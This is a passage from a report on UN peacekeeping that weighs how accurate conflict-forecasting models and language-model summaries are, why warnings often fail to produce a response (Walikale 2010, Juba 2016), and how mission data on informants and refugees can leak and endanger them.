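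The other columns show that in several years, simply looking up the past 12 months of violence in a cell and its neighbours did almost as well as the model. Mittermaier and colleagues used simulated data to test whether such small differences matter. Moving 10 percent of the correct warnings to the wrong cells worsened the score by 0.018 to 0.027. Their best models beat the best simple rule by 0.007 on average. Judged by the simulation, that advantage corresponds to roughly 3 or 4 more correctly placed warnings for every 100 violent cells, or more if the forecasts are noisy. This improvement is real but modest for a mission that already keeps a good map of recent incidents.

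Forecasting no deaths anywhere also beat the last-month rule in all six years, although it would be useless to a mission. It scores well because almost every cell has no deaths. A mission that chose its software by this score alone could end up with a model that hardly ever gives a warning.

Mittermaier and colleagues report that their model is better at predicting where people will die than when. In one cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, it estimated the probability of violence at less than 1 percent, but a significant number of people died. Its false alarms tend to occur next to active fighting, where it raises the estimated risk for a whole group of cells and violence then reaches only some of them.

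The competition covered state-based conflict, in which at least one side is a government. Attacks on civilians are harder to forecast. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) compares a neural network called HydraNet with the 2020 version of VIEWS and with a forecast that assumes nothing changes. The main measure is average precision, which combines the precision of a model's warnings across all thresholds. A random forecast would score about 0.005.

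| Type of violence | No change | VIEWS 2020 | HydraNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting involving a government | 0.13 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Fighting between other armed groups | 0.04 | 0.047 | 0.134 |
| Deliberate killing of civilians | 0.06 | 0.138 | 0.162 |

For killings of civilians, both models score more than twice as well as the no-change rule, but most of their warnings are still wrong, and their performance varied widely from month to month. On another common measure, VIEWS scores 0.900 out of 1 for the same killings, which means it would give a randomly chosen violent cell a higher risk than a randomly chosen quiet one 90 percent of the time. The same forecasts score only 0.138 on the first measure because there are so many quiet cells that even a small share of mistakes produces many false alarms.

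HydraNet's probabilities are also less reliable than its ranking. The Brier score measures how far stated probabilities were from what happened, and lower is better. For killings of civilians, HydraNet scored 0.007, the no-change rule 0.006 and VIEWS 0.003. A mission could reasonably use HydraNet to decide which places to look at first, but it shouldn't take a stated risk of 20 percent literally.

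These models get most of their accuracy from data on past violence. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) reproduces results for an earlier version of VIEWS in which adding conflict history to a basic model raised its average precision from 0.049 to 0.225. Adding all the other themes as well raised it to 0.245. *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction* (2025) questions whether the usual background indicators help at all. A model will therefore mostly confirm to a mission that known trouble spots are dangerous. It will be weakest in a village with no recorded history of violence, where a warning would be most valuable.

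Missions also need warnings on a much shorter timescale. *The geometry of conflict* uses six-month forecasts and argues that three months may be too short for a warning system. Six-month forecasts may suit a ministry planning its aid budget or a mission deciding where to put a base, but they don't help a liaison assistant who hears of a threat for this weekend.

The Armed Conflict Location & Event Data project (ACLED), which records political violence worldwide, runs the Conflict Alert System (CAST), whose forecasts are closer to a mission's timescale. According to ACLED's *CAST methodology*, the system forecasts the number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians in each province for six successive four-week periods. It uses data on recent violence, the activity of different armed actors, violence in neighbouring provinces, peace agreements and population, among other data. ACLED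 publishes new forecasts every week, along with the accuracy of earlier ones.

For May 2025, the system forecast 14,583 violent events worldwide, and ACLED (2025) recorded 1,184 more, a difference of 8 percent. There were 348 more attacks on civilians than forecast. April's total differed from the forecast by only 4 percent, or 542 events, but ACLED recorded 891 more explosions and similar attacks than forecast, so lower counts for other types of violence must have offset part of the error. In December 2024, ACLED recorded 2,677 fewer events than forecast, a difference of 16 percent. Global totals hide some of the error because errors in different countries also cancel out. In May, only five of the countries with at least 20 violent events had totals within 5 percent of their forecasts.

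ACLED's methodology doesn't compare the system's forecasts with simply repeating the previous month's total, but ACLED's reports allow a rough check for May. They imply 14,809 events in April and 15,767 in May, so repeating the April total would have been 958 events too low, which is slightly closer than the forecast. One month of global totals can't show that the system is no better than this rule, and its forecasts for individual provinces may well be better than it. A mission that wanted to use those forecasts should make the same comparison for its own provinces over several years.

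General-purpose language models can also make forecasts by searching the web and reasoning about what they find. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) includes 40 questions about whether violence, protests or deaths would rise above a certain level in a country. The answer was "yes" for only 5 of them, so a forecaster who always answered "no" would have been right 35 times. The model had no direct access to ACLED's data for these questions and relied entirely on web searches, which will probably find little about villages that journalists don't visit.

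### What patrols do to the data

A mission acts on warnings to prevent the attacks they predict. If attackers turn back because a patrol reached the village first, the database will show a warning followed by no attack, just as it would for a false alarm.

In the example with 500 localities, the patrols reach about 1.4 of the four attacks that the model correctly warned of. If they deter all of these, 2.6 attacks remain among the 29 flagged places. Measured precision then falls from 14 percent to 9 percent and measured recall from 80 percent to about 72 percent, so the model appears less accurate when patrols prevent attacks. A model retrained on these records may learn that the warning signs in those villages were harmless, and stop flagging them.

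Patrols can also push the figures the other way, because a mission hears about more attacks in the places it visits. Nobody can tell from the incident counts alone which effect is larger. At a minimum, a mission has to record every patrol and every warning, including the warnings it didn't act on. It could then compare the flagged places it visited with those it didn't.

Even that comparison is unreliable if commanders choose the places that worry them most, since those will already be more dangerous. When several places have similar scores and there are too few patrols for all of them, the mission could choose between them at random. It could then use the places without a patrol to measure how often the warnings are correct, and compare the two groups to measure how much the patrols help. In the example, 19 of the 29 flagged places go without a patrol however the mission chooses, though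 some officers will still find it distasteful to draw lots over people's safety. The method would be indefensible if the mission held back a patrol it could have sent, or ignored other evidence that one village was in greater danger.

### Armed groups adapt, and massacres are rare

Armed groups watch where peacekeepers go. If patrols regularly visit the places that a model flags, attackers can wait until the patrol has left or choose a village that it rarely visits. They could also get friends to phone in false warnings to draw patrols away. A model trained on last year's attacks would then become less accurate because the mission was using it. Public forecasting competitions can measure this effect only if somebody acts on the forecasts and armed groups notice, so their scores probably overstate how accurate a model would be once a mission relied on it for patrols.

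Mass killings pose a different problem, because there are few examples to learn from. In the Munich team's data, the median death toll in a cell with any deaths was 5. A model can learn a good deal about small clashes from such data but very little about how a massacre of several hundred people begins. A single extreme event, such as a war, can also make a model's score much worse from one year to the next. The scores in the table above, where higher is worse, are several times higher for 2021 and 2022 than for the other years, and Mittermaier and colleagues found that yearly averages on this measure follow the number of deaths almost perfectly.

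Some technical choices further reduce the weight of large massacres. HydraNet is trained on the logarithm of one plus the number of deaths, so that a few extreme cases do not dominate. On that scale, 100 deaths count as 4.6 and 1,000 deaths as 6.9, so the larger massacre weighs only one and a half times as much. This is statistically sensible, but a mission with a protection mandate would be unlikely to see the difference as so small.

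Uncertainty ranges don't solve this problem either. ACLED bases its high and low scenarios on the size of the system's past errors in each place. A province that has been calm for years will have produced only small errors, so its range will usually be narrow, and even its high scenario may look reassuring just before a first massacre.

### Errors in translations and summaries

Language models are likely to reach missions sooner than threat scores, because they save time on work that staff already do. Their errors are harder to count, because a wrong summary can stay in a briefing until someone rereads the original, whereas someone can check a forecast, however imperfectly, once its date has passed.

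The most serious mistakes are often small changes in wording. A liaison assistant may write that a trader had heard from a cousin that armed men were planning an attack, and the model's summary may state that armed men are planning an attack. "Men in army uniforms" may become "soldiers", which would turn an uncertain description into an accusation against the host State. A summary of 40 reports may also leave out the only one that mentioned a deadline. A reader who checks only what that summary contains won't notice the omission, because every sentence in it can be true.

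Even a low error rate can produce serious mistakes every day. If a mission uses a language model to summarize 300 reports a day and 1 percent of the summaries contain a serious mistake, that makes three a day. An officer who checks 30 randomly chosen summaries a day would find about one mistake every three days, out of the nine or ten made in that time. These figures are invented, but a mission could easily get real ones by keeping a sample of its reports and asking people who know the area to mark what any summary must include.

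It would have to do this separately for each language. Sarfati's warning that many African languages have too little digital text for this kind of analysis applies at several stages. If a radio station broadcasts 100 threats, and speech recognition, translation and summarising each preserve 90 percent of what they receive, about 73 threats will reach the analyst. In a language with little training data, the first two steps might preserve only 70 percent each, and about 44 would reach the analyst. The second community would then seem to face less hostility than the first, even if the broadcasts were equally threatening. An error rate measured on English news reports would not show this difference.

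The risk grows if a model can also send messages or fill in forms by itself. Colleagues have little reason to suspect an invented entry in SAGE, because they expect entries to come from mission staff. If a model could write to the database through a staff member's account, a false incident could appear on the protection dashboard within hours and later be used to train a forecasting model.

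## Why warnings often fail to produce a response

Even an accurate warning protects civilians only if someone acts on it in time. The International Peace Institute (2020) notes that UN missions have failed to stop attacks when they knew of the risk, when they had received adequate warning, and even when their troops were nearby. A better forecast would have helped little in such cases.

### What the UN's own inspectors found

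*Evaluation of the implementation and results of protection of civilians mandates* (2014), by the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), covered eight missions. The evaluators held 170 interviews, sent each mission a questionnaire, and searched the Secretary-General's reports to the Security Council from 2010 to 2013 for attacks on civilians. They found 507 incidents and checked whether the mission had reported an immediate response to each, meaning a political or military intervention during the attack.

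Missions reported a response in 101 cases, or 20 percent. The share was 68 percent in Abyei, a disputed area between Sudan and South Sudan, 26 percent in Congo, and less than 10 percent in South Sudan and Haiti. The ten deadliest attacks each killed at least 100 people, and missions reported no response during any of them.

The 20 percent figure depends on what missions chose to report, so an intervention that nobody wrote up counts as no response. It also leaves out every attack that peacekeepers prevented. OIOS thought the peacekeepers' presence deterred a great deal of violence but could not measure how much.

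In most attacks, no peacekeepers were at the scene and none arrived before the attack ended. Better forecasts could help with this. But when peacekeepers were present, they almost never used force to protect civilians. Only four missions said they had ever fired a warning shot, and only three had ever fired a shot intended to kill.

OIOS gave several reasons. Members of the Security Council and troop-contributing countries disagreed about when force was justified, and some contingents followed instructions from their own capitals. Many staff did not realise that a mission has to act when the host State cannot or will not. Missions thought they were too weak to fight, and soldiers feared punishment if they used too much force. Their guidance also did not adequately cover ambiguous situations, such as when it was unclear whether a threat was imminent. Early-warning systems had sometimes failed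 at critical moments. One commander wanted "information we can use for the next five hours", a far shorter horizon than any public forecasting system offers.

The UN departments responsible for peacekeeping objected that OIOS had concentrated on force, a last resort, and undervalued political work. This is a fair criticism of the findings on force, but the 20 percent figure already included political interventions. The departments also said that contingents very rarely disobeyed orders, but OIOS knew of no mission that had reported such a case to the Security Council or in its routine reports to headquarters. If missions did not report these cases, headquarters would have seen few of them, however common they were.

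OIOS's *Inspection of the performance of missions’ operational responses to Protection of Civilians* (2018) covered four of the five largest missions from March 2014 to July 2017. According to the International Peace Institute's *OIOS Factsheet* (2020), missions reported responding to 62 percent of incidents. Of these responses, 64 percent came after the incident and 12 percent before it. If the rest came during the incident, missions acted before or during about 22 percent of all incidents.

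The inspectors also found that missions responded more often when they already knew the location of a potential threat and when more civilians died. Distance and the mission's capabilities had little or no relationship with the response rate, which casts doubt on the common explanation that missions fail because they lack resources. But most responses came after the incident, so this finding mainly concerns whether a mission responds at all. Distance could still greatly affect whether it arrives in time.

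### Walikale, 2010

Between 30 July and 2 August 2010, at least 200 fighters from three armed groups attacked 13 villages along a road in Walikale territory, eastern Congo. The UN Joint Human Rights Office's *Final Report of the Fact-Finding Missions* (2011) concludes that they raped at least 387 people, abducted 116 and looted more than 900 houses. About 80 UN soldiers were based at Kibua, 7 kilometres from one end of that stretch of road and 28 kilometres from the other.

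The soldiers had arrived only two or three days before the attacks. They had no interpreter and no specific training in protecting civilians in Congo. They patrolled by day once or twice a week and never at night, although residents said armed groups usually attacked at night. The previous unit had met village chiefs and elders every Monday, but the new commander met only occasionally with one local deputy chief.

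The mission could not easily have foreseen the attack. The armed groups planned the operation around 27 July, intending to attack army positions and loot traders and other civilians. When they reached the road on the evening of 30 July, they found that the army had gone. One of their commanders then allegedly ordered systematic rape to show what the groups could do, so even an informant at the planning meeting would not have heard of that order. The attackers also blocked the road and seized the only hill in the area with phone reception, so villagers could not call for help.

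Accounts differ on when the mission found out:

- Global Issues' *U.N. Weighs Sanctions Against Perpetrators of DRC Mass Rapes* (2010) reported that the UN knew of rebel activity and at least one rape on the first day.
- The UN Joint Human Rights Office writes that the deputy chief reportedly told the base about attacks, looting and alleged rapes on the morning of 1 August.
- Atul Khare, a senior peacekeeping official, told the Security Council that patrols had found signs of looting but heard no reports of rape, and that news of 15 victims came on 5 August. His briefing is in the United Nations' *While State Has Primary Responsibility for Protecting Civilians, Preventing Rapes* (2010).
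- Officials in Congo said that they had heard only ten days after the rapes, from a medical charity, according to CRIN (2010).

Some of these accounts may be compatible, since a warning can reach a base without reaching headquarters. If the deputy chief did warn the base on 1 August, the soldiers did not ignore him, because they sent a patrol that day and another the next. But the villagers were hiding in the forest, so the patrols found empty villages and could not establish what had happened. By then the attacks were in their third day, and even a determined response would have come too late for many of the victims.

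Margot Wallström, then the UN's envoy on sexual violence in conflict, told the Council that peacekeepers should respond to signs including armed groups near villages, looting and blocked roads, without waiting for reports of rape. All three signs were present by 1 August. The army's departure should also have worried the peacekeepers at the base, because it left the villages with only a few poorly armed police.

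Some evidence suggests that even a small armed presence could have helped. Kembe was the only one of the villages where no rapes took place. Local sources said that a militia commander from Kembe had put up a barrier with a few loyal fighters. But the attackers were his allies and may have been unwilling to fight him, whereas UN soldiers at a similar barrier might have had to use force. Several victims in the next village also identified the commander as a rapist.

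Until 1 August, peacekeepers failed in Walikale largely because they lacked information, but a conflict forecast would not have solved that problem. The base needed someone who spoke the local language, a way for villagers to call, and soldiers who got out of their vehicles to talk to people. Khare promised more night patrols, a standard set of questions for villagers, and a study of radio equipment for areas without phone coverage.

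### Juba, 2016

In Juba, the capital of South Sudan, the mission had good information before the crisis began. Fighting between government and opposition forces broke out on 8 July 2016, close to the main UN base and two adjoining camps where more than 27,000 displaced people lived. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon appointed retired Major General Patrick Cammaert to lead an independent investigation. *Letter dated 1 November 2016 from the Secretary-General* (Ban, 2016) gave the Security Council a summary of the findings.

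The mission had seen timely and accurate signs of renewed fighting for weeks. It still failed to prepare properly for three foreseeable problems: displaced people fleeing from the camps into the base, government restrictions on UN movements, and the base being caught in crossfire. The base had more than 1,800 infantry from China, Ethiopia, India and Nepal. The force commander put the head of the Chinese battalion in charge of all of them, but also kept him under a sector headquarters that the fighting had cut off. The contingents received multiple and sometimes conflicting orders.

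At about 15:30 on 11 July, government soldiers broke into Terrain camp, a private compound 1.2 kilometres from the base. About 70 civilians were there, including UN staff and aid workers. The residents alerted the mission at once. Over the following hours, the soldiers killed, raped and tortured people in the compound.

The mission's Joint Operations Centre repeatedly asked for a quick-reaction force. Every contingent refused, saying its troops were fully committed. The government's highest-ranking general sent a liaison officer to help a UN force get through, but no force came.

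By about 19:00, South Sudan's security service had taken most of the residents to safety but left three foreign aid workers behind. The mission knew by 20:40 that they were missing. Later that evening, one of them phoned UN security. The officer who answered was dismissive, did not call back when her phone credit ran out, and did not log the call. A private security company collected the three women at about 07:00 the next day.

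The mission knew almost immediately where the attack was happening and that people needed help. But the contingents could not know whether government soldiers would let them pass, or what would happen at the base while some of their troops were away. They had serious reasons for concern, because gunfire and shells had struck 182 buildings on the base, two Chinese peacekeepers had died in the fighting, and armed soldiers stood outside the main gate. Matt Wells of the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), a research and advocacy group, told IPS (2016) that the peacekeepers had been "out-manned and out-gunned" and obstructed by the government.

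These dangers help to explain the refusals on 11 July, but not what happened on 2 September. That day, attackers assaulted a woman a few metres from the entrance to one of the camps, in plain sight of UN troops and police. Ban's summary records that she screamed and the troops and police did not react. Nearby UN staff officers stepped in and prevented a further assault.

### What stands between a warning and a patrol

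**Distance and aircraft.** *Early Warning and Rapid Response Takes Root in UN Peacekeeping* (Levine-Spound, CIVIC brief, January 2021) describes long rainy seasons and flooding that can cut off roads in all four of the large missions it discusses. In Mali, a military official said the mission could take two to three days to respond to clashes between armed groups. It had too few surveillance aircraft to see where attacks were likely, too few transport helicopters to carry people there and too few attack helicopters to scare off attackers. In Congo, the mission went from more than 100 bases to about 40 in the three years after budget and troop cuts in 2017. It planned to compensate with temporary deployments to places where security was getting worse, but these also needed aircraft and travel money.

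Duursma and Karlsrud cite an inspection that found missions took 2.8 days on average to react to attacks on civilians. The traders in the earlier example had until the weekend to leave. If a mission took that long to act on a report that arrived on Thursday morning, the patrol would arrive on Sunday.

**Layers of approval.** In South Sudan in 2018 and 2019, staff who wanted to fly needed a safety assurance from the government or a special assessment from mission leaders, and Levine-Spound reports that either could delay or prevent a response. Approval can also slow a response on the ground. OIOS found that a local commander had the authority to act if he or she judged that the national authorities would not protect civilians, but was likely to refer such a sensitive decision to superiors. A warning that a model produces ten minutes sooner makes little difference if the decision then takes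 a day.

**Limits set by troop-contributing countries.** Governments place limits, called caveats, on how the UN can use their troops. Some caveats are written into their agreements with the UN. Levine-Spound found that such agreements restricted where some troops in South Sudan could deploy, so a force commander might receive a correct warning and have no suitable unit that was allowed to go. Other caveats are unwritten. Several commanders confirmed to OIOS that they asked their governments for advice about orders and followed it even when it contradicted the UN commander. Planning software can take account of written caveats, but a force commander may discover an unwritten one only when a contingent refuses to move.

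Some contributing governments told OIOS that the risk to their soldiers had become greater than they would accept. A United Nations report on the security of peacekeepers argues that the organisation should refuse caveats, because they weaken the mission and make casualties more likely. Refusing them would be easier if the UN had other troops to choose from.

**Fear of casualties and punishment.** In Juba, the deaths of two peacekeepers and poor medical care for the injured made other peacekeepers less willing to take risks, according to IPS. Soldiers also fear being punished for using force. One person told OIOS, "There are penalties for action, but no penalties for inaction". In a confidential UN survey in 2013, troops said they feared being court-martialled, sent home, docked pay or prosecuted by the International Criminal Court.

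Clear orders seem to help. In 2013 the Security Council authorised a new brigade in Congo to carry out "targeted offensive operations" against armed groups. The mission gave the M23 rebels a public ultimatum and fought them, and they surrendered that year. OIOS took this as a sign that a clear mandate matters most. However, the Council had also sent extra troops for this purpose, so the mandate's wording alone can't explain the result.

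### The early-warning app

The UN also tried to improve the link between warning and response with an early-warning app built on SAGE, its incident database, but the app proved disappointing. An app can get alerts from field offices to commanders faster, but it doesn't fix a shortage of helicopters or a contingent's unwillingness to leave its base. At Terrain camp, the response failed even though the alert arrived immediately.

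Staff also worried that they would be blamed for unanswered alerts. If an office receives 20 alerts in a week and can send patrols to 8 places, 12 alerts will remain on record without a patrol, however well it chooses. If one of those 12 places is attacked, its alert will look like an obvious warning that somebody ignored, because the other 19 will no longer seem important. Formal rules can add to the pressure. The mission in the Central African Republic adopted a procedure in 2019 that requires a rapid response to every early warning.

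Officers who fear blame can protect themselves by sending a brief patrol to mark the alert as answered, or by recording a warning as general tension, which requires them to do less. Either would make the mission's records less reliable and distort any model trained on them. But having no record is also dangerous. The security officer who dismissed the woman's call from Terrain did not log it, and the investigators never identified the officer.

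### Does better prediction save lives?

The case for forecasting in peacekeeping depends on four conditions. The model must predict attacks that the mission would otherwise miss. The warning must reach someone with the authority to respond while there is still time. That person must order a response, and the troops must carry it out. The response must stop the attack rather than move it to another village.

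Public forecasting models partly support the first premise, although they are only modestly better than a good map of recent incidents. The third premise failed at Juba, where the mission had accurate warnings before the fighting and received a direct call for help during it. It also fails whenever a contingent's government has ruled out what the force commander asks for. When aircraft or permits take days to obtain, the response comes too late even if everyone is willing.

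Suppose armed groups plan 100 attacks and a mission has warning of 40. If it responds in time to 20 percent of those warnings, and half of those responses succeed, only four responses succeed across the 100 planned attacks.

| | Warnings of real attacks | Timely responses | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 40 | 8 | 4 |
| Better model, same share answered | 80 | 16 | 8 |
| Better model, no extra patrols | 80 | 8 | 4 |
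| Same model, 60 percent answered | 40 | 24 | 12 |

Doubling the number of correct warnings doubles the number of attacks prevented only if the mission can respond to twice as many. If it cannot, the better model helps only by showing which attacks would be the deadliest or the easiest to stop. In this example, the mission would gain more by responding to the warnings it already has.

Supporters of forecasting can argue that more specific warnings make people more likely to act. A commander who is reluctant to send troops to "somewhere in the district" may be willing to send them to a named village tonight. The 2018 inspection gives this some support, since missions responded more often when they knew the location of a threat beforehand. But this is only a correlation, as missions may know more about places they already care about and might have responded there anyway.

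Events in two neighbouring towns in South Sudan show that a response can be effective but that a warning does not guarantee one. In December 2011, armed youths from the Lou Nuer community destroyed the town of Likuangole. OIOS reports that UN troops were there and did not use force. About 8,000 of the youths then approached the town of Pibor, and the danger was obvious by then. This time the mission moved armoured vehicles into position beside the national army to deter the youths and make them withdraw. Both the obvious danger and the presence of government soldiers prepared to defend the town may have helped to change the mission's behaviour.

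In January 2018, the mission in Congo responded quickly to an outbreak of violence in Djugu, in Ituri province. People interviewed by CIVIC credited a temporary operations centre, where civilian staff, officers and aid workers shared information and decided together where to send patrols and set up mobile bases. Levine-Spound writes that the intervention was "credited with reducing violence". This evidence is encouraging, but it rests on the judgement of people close to the events, and the mission was responding to violence that had already begun. The mission's more recent count of 832 answered alerts also does not show how many attacks the mission prevented.

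Forecasts may be most useful when they come early enough for a mission to deal with the obstacles first. With two months' notice, it could request flight permits, open a temporary base before the rains or find out which contingents are willing to go. Before Congo's election in December 2018, the UN mission there sent mobile teams to likely trouble spots, and some of those involved believed that this had prevented political violence. The mission could plan around the election date, but few threats to a village have a date known in advance.

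## How protection data can harm the people it describes

A warning to a mission creates a record, whether or not a patrol follows. The record may show who gave the warning, where that person lives and whom they accused. If the accused obtain it, the mission has endangered someone who was trying to help. Commanders may share such records with other forces, contingents and suppliers may keep copies, hackers may steal them, and staff may leave them behind when a mission closes. There is good evidence that the UN loses control of records in some of these ways. It is much harder to show that a particular leak led to a particular attack, partly because people who kill informants rarely disclose how they identified them.

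### Why removing the name is not enough

A few ordinary details are often enough to identify a person in a record that omits their name. This is known as re-identification. For example, a database entry might state that on 14 March a teacher in a village of 800 people warned of an attack. The village has four teachers, and everyone there knows that three of them were in the district capital that day to collect their salaries. The village, date and occupation together identify the informant. Deleting the occupation may not help if the entry also repeats something a commander told only five people.

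The UN Department of Peace Operations' *Acquisition of Information from Human Sources for Peacekeeping-Intelligence (HPKI)* (2020) states that information can implicate a source if someone can link it to an area or an event. Staff must therefore assess the risk of reprisals before they approach a source, and give each source an alias. They must keep the list of real names on an encrypted drive and never connect that drive to a networked computer.

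These precautions apply when staff ask a source for information the mission's intelligence plan calls for. They do not cover casual conversations on patrol or the daily reports of community liaison assistants. So a trader who volunteers a warning in the market may get less protection than a source the mission approached.

AI makes re-identification faster. An analyst who took 20 minutes to identify the likely source of one report would need more than 3,300 hours for 10,000 reports, or about two years of full-time work. A language model could extract the place, date and occupation from every report, compare them with phone records, aid lists and social media posts, and rank the likely candidates in a small fraction of that time. Pauwels (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Capture Technologies in Violence and Conflict Prevention*, warns that even metadata, such as who called whom and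 when, can be used to build a "shadow profile" that predicts a person's behaviour. Nobody appears to have published a test of how well this works on mission records. But a wrong match could be as deadly as a correct one. If the software identified the right villager in 70 cases out of 100, an armed group that trusted it would punish 30 people who had not reported anything.

Data can also endanger people without identifying any individual. Oksamytna (2023) notes in *Responsible Management and Use of Data in UN Peace Operations* that patterns in aggregate data may expose ethnic or social groups to attack. For example, a map of at-risk villages without patrols would be as useful to an attacker as to a force commander.

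### People seen with peacekeepers

People are often exposed before any record exists. In Congo, the mission gave new phones or radios to villagers in its alert networks, which made them stand out to the armed groups they were reporting on. It later switched to toll-free hotlines and to prepaid SIM cards for contacts the communities chose. In Mali, fear of reprisals made such networks unworkable. The mission set up hotlines instead, but this took two years because the government was slow to approve them and phone companies worried about the government's reaction. Oksamytna documents the fear but gives no count of reprisals.

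How the information was handled afterwards depended on who had collected it. Human rights staff in Mali removed personal details about witnesses and survivors before sending data to the Joint Operations Centre. The military's daily reports, which went to the same office by email, contained the names, contact details and physical descriptions of civilians patrols had met. In South Sudan, the mission produced a map of small aid projects that named its local partners and sometimes included their photographs. One UN official said that the organisation's data-storage systems "are a sieve". Oksamytna doesn't link the military reports or the map to an attack.

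### National armies and foreign forces

Missions may deliberately share intelligence with the host State's forces, or with foreign forces operating alongside the mission. The UN Department of Peace Operations' *Policy on Peacekeeping-Intelligence* (2019) requires that sharing fall within the mandate and that the head of mission or a delegate approve it. It also requires staff to register and justify each case, and a written arrangement that gives the UN control over any later use.

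The UN's human rights due diligence policy on support to non-UN security forces also covers shared intelligence. It requires the UN to assess the risk that the recipients will commit grave violations. If there are substantial grounds to believe the risk is real, and the authorities do not act to reduce it, the UN must withhold its support.

A written promise not to share a report is hard to enforce once an officer has read it. In the Central African Republic and Mali, Russia's Wagner Group, a private military company, worked closely with the national authorities. *Cybersecurity and UN Peace Operations* (Druet, 2024) reports that Wagner forces, often acting jointly with national security services, obstructed human rights investigations and threatened local UN staff. An army officer could have passed a mission's report to Wagner without the UN knowing. The paper does not document such a case,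 but if one occurred, witnesses who had accused soldiers or their Russian partners and the local staff who had interviewed them would have been in the most danger.

The Mali mission also worked alongside French troops, who fought jihadist groups there until 2022. The 2019 policy allowed the mission to share intelligence with them on the same conditions, but it is hard to establish from public sources what it shared or whether it met those conditions. Druet, Oksamytna and Sarfati discuss how the mission handled data, but none documents a transfer to French forces or a person harmed by one. This is weak evidence that neither occurred, because none of them set out to investigate the question and all three wrote for a series that France's Ministry of Armed Forces funds. The mission's intelligence unit worked partly on NATO and Dutch systems, so the UN probably had no complete record of who could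 read the unit's reports.

A report written to protect a village might mention a shopkeeper who is in contact with a jihadist group. He may support the group, or he may be paying it to leave him alone. If the mission shared the report with a force looking for targets, that force could treat it as a reason to detain or attack him. Even if the mission shared nothing, jihadists who believed that peacekeepers were passing information to the French would have more reason to treat any civilian who spoke to a patrol as an informer.

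### Contingents and suppliers

Troop-contributing countries own some of the equipment that collects data in a mission. This has included drones in Mali and, in Congo, devices that imitate a phone mast and record the identity numbers of nearby phones. Under the 2019 policy, the information belongs to the UN, and contingents must follow UN rules on storing and sharing it. In practice, according to Druet, many of these tools send the data to the contributor's capital for processing, which is known as "reach-back". National security rules may then limit what the contingent can give the mission. Druet concludes that the UN effectively loses control over how such data is used.

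Most people whose phones such a device picks up will not be fighters. A contributing country may be an ally of the host government, or a neighbour with its own interests in the war. Its security services could use the records to trace opposition members or refugees, though Druet reports no case of this.

The UN's ban on clandestine collection is a limited safeguard. The UN Department of Peace Operations defines clandestine activity as secret collection that is illicit or that conflicts with the mission's mandate, legal framework, principles or policies. Secrecy alone doesn't break the rule, so a phone interception device may be permissible even if the phones' owners don't know about it. The ban also covers only how a mission acquires information, so it doesn't stop a contingent from sending lawfully collected data home.

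Commercial suppliers raise a similar problem. The 2019 policy requires contracts to state that all data from a vendor's equipment is the exclusive property of the UN. But missions also use commercial software to monitor social media, and anyone with access to the supplier's logs could learn which people and communities a mission is watching. Druet is particularly concerned about suppliers with close links to a country's defence industry. A language model on a company's servers would increase the risk, because the company would receive the reports themselves.

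The UN has also given SAGE data to ETH Zürich, a Swiss university, to test whether machine learning can help with early warning. Oksamytna writes that the project analyses aggregate patterns and that the university keeps the data on a secure platform for sensitive research. This seems much safer than handing over patrol reports, but in 2023 the UN still had no general policy for such partnerships.

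### Hacking and a hurried exit

In 2019, hackers attacked the file-management system of UN offices in Geneva and Vienna, including the UN human rights office. Reports of a prolonged breach at headquarters in New York followed in 2021. Druet does not report whether the attackers obtained information about witnesses. The UN drew criticism for failing to report the 2019 attack properly, even to its own staff. If an attack does expose witnesses, a delay in telling them leaves them less time to hide or move.

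The hackers in 2019 targeted a system that ran on Microsoft SharePoint, and the UN has since encouraged missions to move documents from email and loose files to SharePoint. This is probably still better than emailing lists of names. SAGE also lets a mission restrict personal details to authorised users. But an intruder who breaks into a central database finds everything in one place, already sorted by village and date. Druet adds that human rights investigators get some training against sophisticated spyware, but other mission offices do not.

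People inside a mission can also leak information. In Mali, several attacks or attempted attacks disrupted UN flights even though the mission changed its flight schedules every week, and the mission concluded that someone had leaked the schedules. Local staff came under suspicion, but Oksamytna presents their involvement only as a possibility. Treating all local staff as suspects would harm missions, which depend on their language skills and contacts.

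The Malian government then asked the UN mission, MINUSMA, to leave, and the Security Council ended its mandate on 30 June 2023 and gave it until 31 December to withdraw. According to MINUSMA's *Note to Correspondents*, the mission completed an accelerated withdrawal from its northern base at Tessalit on 21 October but was still worried about a convoy that had to drive more than 550 kilometres to Gao. MINUSMA publicly explained how it dealt with contingents' equipment, other assets and its camps.

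What happened to the mission's data is less clear. The 2019 policy required the mission to transfer its intelligence products to the UN Archives. The data in SAGE was probably easier to preserve, because a team at headquarters maintains the system. Copies on personal devices are more worrying. Oksamytna found that UN staff kept sensitive information on flash drives and that some had only recently considered encrypting them. This does not show that the mission left such files behind, but a Malian who had reported abuses by soldiers still had to live in the country after the peacekeepers left and could not check whether it had.

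### The Rohingya registration

The best-documented case of protection data reaching a dangerous recipient involves the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, rather than a peacekeeping mission. The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority from Myanmar, and more than 800,000 have fled or been expelled to Bangladesh since 2016. In 2018, UNHCR and the Bangladeshi government began jointly registering the refugees, who gave fingerprints, iris scans, photographs and details of their families and home villages. In return they received a "Smart Card", which they needed to get food, health care and other aid.

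Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) reports that Bangladesh submitted at least 830,000 names to Myanmar between 2018 and 2021, along with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could decide who was eligible to return. Myanmar agreed to take back about 42,000. UNHCR confirmed that the lists from 2019 onwards used data from the joint registration, including thumbprint images, but said it had played no part in drawing up the lists.

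The transfer is established, but the refugees and UNHCR disagree about consent and harm. Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees, 21 of whom had been on the lists of people Myanmar had cleared to return.

| Question | Refugees interviewed | UNHCR |
|---|---|---|
| Did staff ask permission to share data with Myanmar? | 23 of the 24 said no | Staff always asked, and the vast majority agreed |
| Could people refuse and still get the card? | The one man who was asked thought not | Yes |
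| Did the sharing harm anyone? | All 21 on the lists hid in other camps, fearing forced return | Its monitoring had found no harm |

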